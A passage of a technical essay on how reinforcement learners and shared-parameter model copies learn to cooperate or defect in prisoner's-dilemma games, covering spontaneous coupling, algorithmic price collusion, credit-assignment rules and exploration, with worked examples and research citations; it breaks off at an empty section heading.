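The theorem about value learners has three conditions: enough exploration, accurate Q-values in the limit, and convergence.

Without enough exploration, an agent may never learn that defecting earns more points. Suppose two copies start with a Q-value of 0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and always take the action with the higher value. They both cooperate, receive 1 point each, and raise their estimate for cooperating towards 1, so neither ever tries defecting. Bell and colleagues show that an agent that stops exploring must still meet a weaker condition if it converges: all the actions it continues to take must have equal value. This allows permanent cooperation, since any policy that always takes the same action meets the condition, but it rules out a stable mixture of cooperating and defecting, because the values of the two actions always differ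 by 1 point.

Endless exploration at a fixed rate has a different effect. Suppose the agent chooses by a softmax over its Q-values with temperature T, where a higher temperature means more random choices. Defecting is worth 1 more, so if the Q-values are accurate,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(1/T)).

At a temperature of 0.5, the agent cooperates about 12% of the time, and at 0.2 less than 1%. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) analyses two such learners with equal temperatures. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does, the learners reach the same resting point from any start, and the cooperation that remains there is random exploration.

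Accurate Q-values are harder to learn when the copy is learning too, because past rewards came from playing against policies the copy no longer follows. Bell and colleagues show that an agent that stores a separate value for each action still learns accurate values with Q-learning or SARSA, two standard update rules, if its policy converges, it tries every action infinitely often, the learning rates follow a suitable schedule and rewards vary continuously with the policy. The points game meets the last condition because its average rewards are linear in p. A large neural network has no such guarantee, but the theorem still applies if its estimates become accurate.

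The theorem applies only to agents that converge, and some don't seem to. Bell and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that picks each move with the same probabilities as the agent, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Mixing the three moves evenly is ratifiable, but it loses 3 points a round on average, while always playing rock would draw every round. In their simulations, agents that mostly took the highest-valued move kept switching between moves, staying with each one longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax agents also fail to converge in this game.

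They also prove limits on how often an agent can take each action in the long run if its policy never settles. These results cover agents that take their highest-valued action with a probability approaching 1. If the frequencies of such an agent's actions converge, all actions with a positive long-run frequency must earn the same reward when played constantly. In the points game, constant cooperation earns 1 and constant defection earns 0, so they can't both have a positive long-run frequency. But these results don't rule out an agent that cooperates in nearly every round and keeps having occasional spells of defection. During such a spell its copy defects too, so the Q-value of defecting falls, possibly before the agent has unlearned the high value of cooperating.

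Simulated Q-learners can cooperate for long periods. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs that explore 1% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains only 0.2 points. The pairs reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on the learning rate and the weight the agents put on future rewards.

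## Accidental correlation between independent learners

Two value learners in the points game may never settle on one action, but if they do, it is defection. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes pairs that keep switching between cooperating and defecting, at nearly the same time, and cooperate in most rounds. Each learner has its own table of Q-values, makes its own random draws and cannot react to the other's last move, so the two are copies only in that they share a learning algorithm. Their actions still become correlated, which the paper calls *spontaneous coupling*.

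### How the learners fall into step

In the game, two players each start with $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player who keeps their $2 still gets half the pool.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2g | g |
| You defect | 2 + g | 2 |

Cooperating lowers your payoff by 2 − g and raises the other player's by g. When g is 4/3, the other player gains twice what you lose, so this is the points game in different units.

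The learners use *ε-greedy* exploration. They take the action with the higher Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick one of the two actions at random, so they try the lower-valued action in a fraction ε/2 of rounds. In simulations with ε = 0.1, pairs learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with brief spells of mutual defection.

Here is one such spell with g = 1.8. Mutual cooperation pays $3.60, cooperating alone $1.80, defecting alone $3.80 and mutual defection $2. The step size is 0.05, the learners ignore future rewards, and the starting values are illustrative.

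| Round | You | Your copy | Your Q-values (cooperate, defect) | Copy's Q-values (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3.500, 3.490 | 3.500, 3.480 |
| 1 | Defect, as an experiment | Cooperates | 3.500, 3.506 | 3.415, 3.480 |
| 2 | Defect | Defects | 3.500, 3.430 | 3.415, 3.406 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperates | 3.505, 3.430 | 3.424, 3.406 |

In round 1 you experiment with defecting, which pays well and raises your value for defecting above your value for cooperating. Your copy cooperated while you defected, so its value for cooperating falls below its value for defecting. In round 2 you both defect and get only $2, much less than either of you expected. Your values for defecting both drop, and in round 3 you both cooperate again.

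Your estimate of the value of cooperating did not change while you were defecting, because you only update the action you take. It still reflects earlier rounds in which your copy cooperated too, so you never learned what cooperating earns while your copy is defecting. As you later experiment with defecting against a cooperating copy, your estimate for defecting slowly rises, and the cycle starts again.

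### How cooperating can look better on average

The points game shows how this affects a learner's averages. Let ε be 0.2, so each learner tries its lower-valued action in 10% of rounds. Suppose both learners prefer cooperating for 100 rounds and both prefer defecting for another 100, and that each combination of moves occurs in exact proportion to its probability.

| | Both prefer cooperating | Both prefer defecting | All 200 rounds |
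|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Only you cooperate | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Only your copy cooperates | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Both defect | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Your average score when you cooperate | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Your average score when you defect | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Defecting earns 1 point more in each phase, yet cooperating earns 0.28 more on average over all 200 rounds. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because 90 of the 100 rounds in which you cooperate fall in the phase when your copy usually cooperates too. The correlation r is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, the same as for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be a 90% or a 10% cooperator.

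A Q-learner gives recent rewards more weight, so its Q-values at any moment differ from these averages. But it also pools the two phases, because it keeps only one value for each action.

### The exploration threshold

To find out when coupling can last, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with their averages, which is accurate when the steps are very small and frequent. They also assumed that both learners start with the same Q-values. Under these assumptions, cooperation can persist if

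ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At or above this threshold, both learners end up preferring to defect, whatever their starting values. Below it, the outcome depends on those values. The fraction (2 − g)/g is what a player loses by cooperating divided by what the other player gains. In the points game this fraction is 1/2, so the threshold is about 0.29. For g = 1.8 the threshold is about 0.67. Researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less, which is below both thresholds.

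The threshold condition can be rearranged as (1 − ε)² > (2 − g)/g. The left side is the value of r when the learners spend half their time in each phase, and no other division of their time gives a higher r. So cooperation can persist only if switching together can produce enough correlation for r times the gain to exceed the cost, which is when evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating.

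Below the threshold, learners that reach the cooperative outcome settle where their two Q-values are equal. Neither value drifts there, so each must equal the average reward that follows its action. In the points game, those averages are equal only when r = 1/2. With ε = 0.2, this happens when the learners prefer cooperating 83% of the time. With ε = 0.1, it happens at 94%, and each learner earns about 0.89 points a round. Skyrms's deliberating agent also stops changing where r = 1/2.

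Learners with unequal starting values never reach this resting point. Their Q-values move chaotically, so a tiny change in the starting values leads to a completely different path. But in one such run that Banchio and Mantegazza plotted, both learners spent more than 90% of the time valuing the two actions almost equally.

Coupling may not occur in the points game in practice, although the formula allows it. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulated the same game with a step size of 0.1 and detected no coupling when g was below 1.4, a range that includes the points game. Conjeaud notes that the detection method may have missed some cases. Another likely reason is that a learner that returns to cooperating one round too early loses much more in the points game than when g is 1.8, so the pair falls out of step more easily.

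### Learning rules that are immune

Coupling depends on the learner updating its two values at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates all its values equally fast will learn a dominant strategy if the game has one, even if its opponent uses a different algorithm.

A learner could achieve this by always acting at random, but then it would never use what it had learned. A better way is to work out after each round what the other action would have earned against the same move, and update both values. In the points game, defecting would always have earned 1 more. If G is the Q-value of defecting minus the Q-value of cooperating, every round changes it by the rule

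G ← (1 − α) G + α,

so G approaches 1 from any starting point. With a step size of 0.1 and G at −0.5, defecting has the higher value after four rounds.

Policy-gradient learners with separate draws also avoid the trap on average, because the copy's contribution cancels out of their update.

### Prices above the competitive level

Economists study coupling because many firms let algorithms set their prices. In an example from Banchio and Mantegazza, two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. The number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lower price. They buy them all from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price.

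If each firm updates only the value of the price it charged, some starting values lead both firms to the high price, but if each updates the values of both prices, the firms always end up at the low price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had earlier found the same contrast in simulations with 100 possible prices.

Coupling can also lead learners to divide up a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose algorithms chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was a dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand name. This doubled their expected earnings from 0.3 to 0.6 a round. An auctioneer can make such coupling less likely by telling bidders what other bids would have earned them. Google's display advertising auctions already report the minimum bid that would have won.

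In these examples the learners experiment randomly and independently, and only their estimates become correlated. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies firms whose experiments are correlated too. The firms use an *upper confidence bound* algorithm, which picks the price with the highest estimated profit after adding a bonus for prices it has tried less often. According to Banchio and Mantegazza's summary, the correlated experiments keep prices above the competitive level.

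An upper confidence bound algorithm needs no random draw, so two firms that use it and have identical records will test the same price at the same time. Two such learners in the points game might first both cooperate and earn 1, then both defect and earn 0. As long as their records stayed identical, their moves would never differ. Their r would be 1, and they would cooperate in a growing share of rounds. Random variation in sales would make two firms' records differ, which should weaken the correlation.

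### Unequal and self-chosen exploration rates

The threshold formula assumes that both learners explore equally often. Conjeaud let two owners each choose an exploration rate for their Q-learner and then collect its long-run average payoff.

In simulations with g = 1.7, the learner that explored more learned sooner that defecting was advantageous, and it exploited the other learner until that one caught up. This gives each owner a reason to raise their own learner's exploration rate. But very unequal rates make coupling less likely, and if either rate is too high, the cooperative phases disappear. Except for one in which neither learner explores, the equilibria in these simulations had more exploration than was best for the two owners together.

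Conjeaud also proved that in every pure-strategy equilibrium, both owners earn more than they would from constant mutual defection. The proof relies on each owner's option to turn exploration off. A learner that never explores eventually defects for good against an opponent that explores. The opponent also learns to prefer defecting, but still occasionally cooperates when it explores. If the opponent's ε is 0.1 in the points game, it cooperates in 5% of rounds, so it averages −0.05 while the learner that never explores averages 0.1. If neither explores, some starting values lock both into cooperating, so their expected payoff is also above zero. An owner whose long-run payoff is zero or less could therefore always do better by turning exploration off.

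### Whether the cooperation lasts

Another way to test this cooperation is to keep the step size fixed, let the exploration rate shrink towards zero, and find the states in which the learners still spend a positive share of their time. Such states are *stochastically stable*. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, used this method to work out when memoryless Q-learners end up cooperating and when defecting.

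With ε-greedy exploration, only mutual defection is stochastically stable. One learner experimenting at a time is enough to break up mutual cooperation. But once both have learned how little cooperating alone earns, they can leave mutual defection only if both try cooperating in the same round. With ε = 0.01, at least one learner tries its lower-valued action about once in 100 rounds, but both do so in the same round only about once in 40,000.

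Softmax exploration can give a different result, because the further an action's value falls below the best, the less often the learner tries it. Learners that value defecting much less than cooperating therefore seldom try defecting. Under the condition in Dolgopolov's 2021 draft, whether learners end up cooperating or defecting depends on the learning rate and the payoffs. In the points game, they defect at every learning rate. If cooperating gave the other player 9 points instead of 2, they would cooperate at a learning rate of 0.05 and defect at 0.01. Slow learners need a longer run of joint experiments to get from defection back to cooperation, so a low enough learning rate always leads to defection.

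*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) extended the ε-greedy result to pricing games and auctions with many possible actions, and to learners that care about future rewards. Again, only the state in which both learners play the Nash equilibrium is stochastically stable. But the learners can take extremely long to reach it, and the time grows faster than exponentially as they put more weight on future rewards.

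The delay occurs because these learners move an action's value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of their best action. If the best action has a value of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, an experiment that earns nothing still moves the tested action's value towards 9. A failed experiment can therefore restore a value that earlier bad results had lowered. When Xu and Zhao stopped even one of the two learners from making unprofitable experiments, the pair reached the equilibrium in a reasonable time.

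Xu and Zhao call coupling "the appearance rather than the essence" of this kind of collusion, because the Q-values can move closer to the equilibrium even while the actions cycle. Their theorem is compatible with the threshold formula because Banchio and Mantegazza hold the exploration rate fixed and make the steps very small, while stochastic stability holds the steps fixed and makes exploration very rare. A deployed pricing algorithm runs for a limited time with a step size and exploration rate that are not especially small, so it may stay coupled for as long as anyone uses it. For learners that remember past rounds, *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) gives conditions under which all stochastically stable outcomes are collusive.

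### Evidence or estimation error

A coupled learner behaves much like an agent that follows EDT. At the resting point, its two Q-values are the average outcomes given each act, which are what EDT compares. The learners' acts really are correlated, because the learners share an algorithm and have learned from the same rounds. When one cooperates, the other usually does too, and both earn far more than two defectors would.

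The alternative reading is that the learner has misjudged defection. In the table of 200 rounds, defecting earns 1 point more in either phase, and the learner's own Q-values show which phase it is in. Given the action the learner currently prefers, the action it takes depends only on its own random draw, so it gives no further evidence about the copy and r is zero. This is the tickle defence, with the Q-values as the tickle. An EDT agent that could read its own Q-values would therefore defect. The Q-learner cooperates because its update pools rounds from both phases, even though its Q-values could be used to separate them.

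The argument from the learner's own Q-values supports this second reading better than the immune learning rules do, because it doesn't assume causal decision theory (CDT). Under the immune rules, the learner is also told what the other action would have earned with the copy's move held fixed, and cooperation disappears. But CDT makes that same comparison, so a defender of EDT can say that the designer built CDT into the update and that the learner's defection doesn't show it had been making a mistake.

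However, it only shows that defecting scores more in a single round. If a learner defected in every round from then on, its copy would soon learn to defect too. In the points game with ε = 0.1, the permanent defector would average 0.1 points a round, compared with about 0.89 at the coupled resting point. Its defections cause that loss by changing what the copy learns, so a CDT agent that looked far enough ahead would count the loss as a reason to cooperate.

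## Shared parameters and credit for the copy's action

The coupled Q-learners shared only an algorithm, so either could drift towards defecting without the other. When two copies act from one set of parameters, any update that lowers p lowers q by the same amount, so neither can become less cooperative than the other. Under the most common training method, such copies still learn to defect. They learn to cooperate only if the update counts the copy's action or the copy's reward as well as the agent's own.

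### The joint gradient

When two copies share parameters, each copy's expected payoff is u(p,p) = p, as in self-play. The derivative of this payoff is the joint gradient:

d/dp u(p,p) = ∂u/∂p + ∂u/∂q = −1 + 2 = +1.

The −1 is the own-action gradient, which independent learners follow. The +2 is what you gain as your copy becomes more cooperative.

Both derivatives describe the same game correctly, but they hold different things fixed. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between a Nash equilibrium and a best shared policy, which no change that all players make together can improve.

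The forum post *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* covers the cases in between by extending Nash equilibrium to players who expect the other player's probability of cooperating to change when they change their own. It uses the payoffs of the points game with 1 added to each. If you expect your copy's probability to move by a fraction k of any change in yours, your gradient is −1 + 2k, so you become more cooperative when k is above 1/2. The threshold for r was also 1/2, though r describes single actions and k describes whole policies.

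In one of the post's examples, each player expects their policies to be more entangled the closer their probabilities of cooperating are. Mutual defection is then not an equilibrium, because two players who always defect have identical policies and so expect to move together. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are two asymmetric outcomes. In one of these, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time.

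In training, k is not a matter of belief. The update rule fixes it.

### Three ways to assign credit

Call the two copies' actions a₁ and a₂ and their rewards R₁ and R₂. As before, ∇ log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely. Leaving out baselines, a developer could update the shared parameters θ in any of these ways:

| Name | Change in θ | Average change with a softmax policy |
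|---|---|---|
| Pooled own rewards | α [R₁ ∇ log π(a₁) + R₂ ∇ log π(a₂)] | −2α p(1 − p) |
| Joint credit | α R₁ [∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂)] | +α p(1 − p) |
| Team reward | α (R₁ + R₂) [∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂)] | +2α p(1 − p) |

Pooling own rewards trains defection, and the other two train cooperation. To see why, take p = 0.5 and a step size of 1, with a baseline of 0.5 for a single reward and 1 for the team's. A single round then changes θ as follows:

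| You | Your copy | Pooled own rewards | Joint credit | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Cooperate | Defects | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperates | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Defects | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Average | | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

The three columns differ most in the mismatched rounds. With pooled own rewards, the lone cooperator's low reward makes cooperating less likely, and the lone defector's high reward makes defecting more likely, so both changes push the shared network toward defecting. With joint credit, a mismatched round multiplies one reward by the update directions for both actions. These directions are opposite and cancel exactly when p is 0.5, leaving only the matched rounds, which push the network toward cooperating.

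### Pooling each copy's own experience

Pooling the copies' experience is popular because it gives the algorithm more data from each match. Ten copies in one match produce ten records of observations, actions and rewards, and the algorithm can learn from all of them as if they came from one agent.

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that this update has the same expected direction as picking one copy at random and improving that copy's reward while every other copy keeps the current policy. Using more copies makes the estimate less noisy, but it is still an estimate of the own-action gradient.

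They also define a shared equilibrium as a policy that is a best response to itself in a game where each move is the choice of a whole policy. They prove that such training reaches an approximate shared equilibrium in finitely many steps if each update gains at least some minimum amount against the previous policy and the game has a property they call extended transitivity. A game has this property if there is a bounded measure of skill that rises by at least some fixed amount whenever a policy beats its predecessor's self-play score by a given margin.

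The points game has this property, and the skill is 1 − p. A new policy that cooperates with probability y, playing against an old one that cooperates with probability x, scores x − y more than the old policy scored against itself. Every gain of 0.05 therefore lowers the cooperation rate by at least 0.05, and training that starts at p = 0.5 has no such gains left after at most ten updates. This training improves a measure of skill by which the best player always defects.

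All of this still holds if the copies can tell each other apart. Vadori and colleagues let the shared network see each agent's type, so that different agents can behave differently. In the points game, labeling the players would only let the network learn to defect separately as Player 1 and as Player 2.

### Crediting the copy's action, or sharing its reward

Joint credit treats both copies' actions as choices of one policy. The probability of a round is π(a₁) times π(a₂), and both factors depend on the same θ, so the gradient of the expected value of R₁ has a term for each action. Dropping the term for a₂ gives the own-action gradient. Because rewards are symmetric, it makes no difference on average which copy's reward the developer uses.

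Team reward produces the same result in a different way. Its formula expands to the two products in the pooled update plus two cross terms, R₁ ∇ log π(a₂) and R₂ ∇ log π(a₁). On average, the pooled products contribute −2p(1 − p) and the cross terms contribute +4p(1 − p). In the points game, the team's reward is the number of copies that cooperated, so even an independent learner with its own parameters would learn to cooperate if given that reward.

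*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested team rewards in nine simulated social dilemmas. One of these, Coins, has the payoffs of the running example. Two agents walk around a room collecting coins, each belonging to one of them. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking the other agent's coin also takes 2 points from that agent. An agent that leaves the other's coin alone therefore gives up 1 point and spares the other a loss of 2. Agents that shared a policy network scored 39 when they learned from their own rewards and 164 when they learned from a common reward.

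Guo and colleagues also tried intermediate settings, in which each agent counts a point for the other as a fraction w of a point for itself. Taking the other's coin is then worth 1 − 2w, which is 0.5 at w = 0.25 and 0 at w = 0.5. The scores match this arithmetic well, since they rise from 93 at w = 0.25 to 162 at w = 0.5 and hardly improve at higher w.

Sharing the whole reward can lower scores when there are more agents. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Agents scored 0 with individual rewards, 970 with a common reward, and about 1,780 when w was 0.5, though results at that setting varied widely between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard to learn which agent's actions earned it, and lets some agents do less and rely on others' work. But in their Gift Refinement game, where agents can triple a token's worth by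 giving it away, any move away from a fully common reward lowered scores substantially, from 505 to 342 at w = 0.75.

Joint credit and team reward both train cooperation when the other player is a copy, but they differ when it is a stranger with a fixed policy. The stranger's action doesn't depend on θ, so joint credit reduces to the own-action gradient and trains defection. Team reward still counts the 2 points the stranger receives, so it trains cooperation. If the policy's input shows whether its opponent is a copy, joint credit would train it to cooperate only with copies, while team reward would train it to cooperate with everyone.

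Piche and colleagues trained negotiating models on total reward, and their results show the risk of helping everyone. Against selfish models, these models scored only 17.5, about a third of what they earned against each other. Joint credit doesn't protect a policy that can't recognise its copies, because an agent that always cooperates loses to a defector however it was trained.

Joint credit is also unsuitable for agents with separate parameters, because it would train both agents to raise R₁. The first would learn to defect and the second to cooperate.

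### Perturbing the shared parameters

The fourth rule doesn't assign credit to actions at all. The developer adds a small random change to the shared parameters, lets both copies play with the changed version, and scores the whole match. Changes that score well then pull θ in their direction:

Δθ = (α/σ) F(θ + σε) ε,

where ε is a random vector, σ sets the size of the change, and F is one copy's score in the match. This is an *evolution strategy*, a method that *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* describes as optimising a network's weights directly instead of by gradient-based backpropagation.

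Whether the method trains cooperation or defection depends on whether both copies receive the change or only one does. Suppose p is currently 0.5 and the changes move it to 0.6 or 0.4. If both copies receive the same change, each scores 0.6 at p = 0.6 and 0.4 at p = 0.4, so the method favours more cooperation. If one copy changes and the other stays at 0.5, the changed copy scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4 at p = 0.6 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 at p = 0.4, so the method favours defection.

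A reader makes the same suggestion in the comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a forum post about a language model trained on this game. The reader proposes identical perturbations whenever the model is told it faces a clone. Another commenter asks whether ordinary training would also start to favour cooperation if the developer added random noise to the weights.

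Suppose each match in the points game uses freshly perturbed parameters, the same for both copies, and the developer pools all the matches and reinforces whichever *action* scored better on average. Across the pool, cooperators outscore defectors by 2r − 1, so cooperating comes out ahead only if r is above 1/2, the same threshold as for an EDT agent. Reaching it would take a very large amount of noise. If the noise moves p between 0.4 and 0.6, r is only 0.04, and defecting still scores 0.92 more. An evolution strategy detects the benefit of cooperating even when the noise is small, because it compares matches rather than the actions within them.

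This approach is less efficient. Each change to the parameters affects all of them at once and is evaluated with a single score, so large networks may need a great many matches.

### Differentiating through the copy's action

If the payoff formula u(p,q) is known, a program can compute the joint gradient without sampling by using the same network output for both p and q and applying the chain rule. Theorists call such a game differentiable. The same approach works without randomness if the action is itself a number. For example, each copy might choose how much of a point to give up, from 0 to 1, with the other receiving twice that amount.

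In a differentiable game, the choice between the two gradients can come down to a single line of code. Machine-learning libraries have an instruction that makes the program treat a value as a constant when it calculates derivatives. Applying it to the copy's action removes the +2 and leaves −1. The payoff the program reports is identical with and without that line, so a developer who watches only the score of a single match would not notice the difference until training had gone on for a while. (Learners that anticipate how their copy will learn differentiate through the copy's next update, which is a separate calculation.)

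Direct differentiation fails when the copies sample discrete moves, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the sampled move unchanged and occasionally flips it, so the move has no useful derivative. It also fails if the game runs in outside software that returns only a score. In either case, the developer needs a *score-function estimate*, like those in the credit table, which multiplies a reward by ∇ log π(a). This requires only the probability of the action taken, not a formula for the payoff. Language models choose discrete words, so training them on a game's outcome normally involves such an estimate. For joint credit, the developer also needs a record of what the copy did, which is easy to keep when both copies belong to one training run.

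A compromise is to relax the action by replacing the yes-or-no choice with an intermediate number during training. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) set the precedent in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained teams of agents that see different things and must invent a code to tell each other what they see.

In the simpler of two methods for learning to communicate, sending a message is an action with its own Q-value. The agents may share one network, with each agent's index as an extra input so that they can specialise. But no gradient passes between agents, so a sender learns whether a message was useful only by trial and error. In the other method, the sender's network outputs a real number during training. The program adds noise to this number, squashes it to between 0 and 1 and feeds it to the receiver's network. The gradient of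 the receiver's error can then flow back through the message into the sender's network. After training, the sender transmits only a 1 or a 0, depending on whether its number is positive.

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods with and without shared parameters, so sharing a network and passing gradients between agents were already separate design choices in 2016. But their agents always received one team reward, so no agent had a reason to mislead another. Passing gradients helped the agents find a code for communicating, but the experiments don't show how it would affect agents that gain by defecting.

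### When the best shared policy is a mixture

In the points game, the best shared policy is to always cooperate, so it doesn't matter whether the copies can randomise. Raise the lone defector's payoff from 2 to 4 and this changes:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 4 | 0 |

The expected payoff is now u(p,q) = 4q − p − 2pq, and for copies with the same p and separate draws it is

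u(p,p) = 3p − 2p².

The joint gradient is 3 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.75. Copies that cooperate 75% of the time earn an average of 3 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.5625 = 1.125 points each, more than the 1 point they would get by always cooperating. When one copy cooperates and the other defects, the pair now gets 3 points in total, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation, so the copies do better by mismatching fairly often, as long as they rarely both defect. At p = 0.75 they mismatch in 37.5% of rounds and both defect in 6.25%.

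Joint credit and team reward can both reach this policy. Pooled own rewards can't, because the own-action gradient is −1 − 2q, which is even steeper than before. At the 75% policy, a copy that shifted alone towards defecting would gain 2.5 points per unit decrease in p.

Small errors in the mixture reduce the payoff only slightly, and any p between 0.5 and 1 earns at least 1 point. A bigger risk is that the copies fail to randomise separately. If their actions have correlation r, measured over many rounds, each copy's payoff drops by 2r p(1 − p). A policy of cooperating 75% of the time then earns 1.125 − 0.375r, which is less than full cooperation earns when r is above 1/3. If the copies share a random draw, their actions always match and this policy earns 0.75. For r of 1/2 or more, no mixture beats always cooperating.

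Rounding causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains a language model to cooperate 75% of the time and then deploys it so that it always picks the most likely next word. If a single word determines the choice, both instances cooperate every time and earn 1. If training had stopped at 45%, which earns 0.945 with separate draws, both would defect every time and earn nothing. A relaxed action has the same problem if the deployed program rounds it, because the copies never achieve the 1.125 scored in training.

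Language models may be poor at choosing differently from their copies even when they sample normally, because long reasoning from the same prompt tends to arrive at the same answer. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of language models in several kinds of games. Some models used the knowledge that they faced a copy when the goal was to match. When the goal was to choose differently, the copies were more likely to make the same choice. Telling them about their shared identity didn't help, since it gave them no way to decide who should do what, and it could push both towards the same rule of thumb.

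Emmons and colleagues give a cooperative example of the same difficulty, in which two identical taxis must serve passengers going to two different places. The best policy the taxis can share is for each to choose a destination by tossing a coin. If they shared a policy without randomness, both would choose the same destination and leave one group of passengers behind every time.

Labeling the copies works better than having them randomize. If one prompt says "Player 1" and the other says "Player 2", a shared policy can learn to cooperate in one role and defect in the other. The pair then gets 3 points every round, an average of 1.5 each if the roles are assigned at random. This is fair only on average, and it depends on both copies interpreting the labels the same way.

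### Exploration in a population with one network

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose edges wrap around. The agents share one network, and each learns from its own reward. In every step, each agent chooses one action and plays it in a prisoner's dilemma with each of its four neighbours. Its reward is the average of the four payoffs.

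Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 1 + D and a lone cooperator gets −D, where D measures how harsh the dilemma is. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by D and raises the other player's by 1 + D. The points game has the same structure but is harsher. Its ratio of the other player's gain to the cooperator's loss corresponds to D = 1, whereas D here ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. In a single round, the own-action gradient is −D, while the joint gradient is +1 whatever D is.

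All 900 agents use one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action. Its input is five bits: the last moves of the agent's four neighbours and the agent's own last move. Agents choose actions by softmax over the Q-values, at a temperature that falls steadily during 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee summarise exploration as B, the average temperature over the first half of training. After training, they switch learning off and measure cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. They repeat each condition with 30 random seeds.

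With little exploration, the agents cooperated at a high rate, even when the payoffs favoured defecting. Cooperation fell steadily as either B or D rose. At D = 0.25, it stayed fairly high up to a B of about 0.2 and then declined. As exploration increased, the share of cooperative actions exceeded 55% only in milder dilemmas. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave nearly the same curves, and so did networks with random links, as long as every agent had four neighbours. In a small-world network, which adds long-range shortcuts, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

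Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the shared network. Each agent's exploration disturbs its neighbours' rewards, and all these disturbances enter one pool of training data. The five-bit input also doesn't show how far training has progressed. Four cooperating neighbours may be a stable cluster at one time and a chance grouping among defectors at another, but the network has to give both situations the same value. As exploration increased, the gap between the Q-values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, although training remained stable.

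Their best evidence that missing information is part of the cause comes from changing the network's input. When the network also received the current temperature and a measure of training progress, cooperation rose slightly with exploration instead of falling. Either signal alone was much less reliable, and the temperature alone made things worse at high exploration.

The evidence against sharing itself is weaker. Weng and Lee split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, and found that the threshold for D recovered somewhat at high exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the criterion from 55% to 15% to make the comparison. Less sharing made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, partly because cooperation was already lower.

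They also argue that one network eventually runs out of capacity to represent conflicting signals, but a network with 96 hidden units has ample room to store two values for each of the 32 possible five-bit inputs. Enlarging the network raised cooperation at low exploration but did not stop the decline. The agents also cannot be at very different stages of learning, because they all use the same parameters and the pool of 90,000 experiences covers only the last 100 steps.

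Some of the decline may be indifference rather than a learned preference for defecting. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent whose two Q-values differ by 0.02 picks the better action only 55% of the time. A test with greedy agents should distinguish the two explanations. Weng and Lee report one, but they describe setting the temperature to 1, which makes choices more random in their softmax formula.

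Each agent in this experiment learned from its own reward, so the training resembles the pooled update, and in a one-shot game more exploration should help agents learn that defecting earns them more. If so, the surprising result is that agents cooperated at low exploration. Agents that see their neighbours' last moves and value future rewards might sustain cooperation by reciprocity, or they might have explored too little to unlearn it. Weng and Lee did not try team reward or joint credit, either of which would show whether exploration still breaks cooperation when the gradient pushes agents towards it.

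## Copies that share one payoff

With team reward, both copies in the points game receive one point for each copy that cooperated. This makes it a *common-payoff game*, in which all players always receive the same payoff. Many copies play such games without any special reward scheme, for example when one company runs a fleet of self-driving taxis or several instances of a language model work on one task. No copy can gain at another's expense, so the conflict between the own-action gradient and the joint gradient disappears. Coordination can still be difficult, because copies that share a policy may need to do different things.

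### Why the two gradients agree

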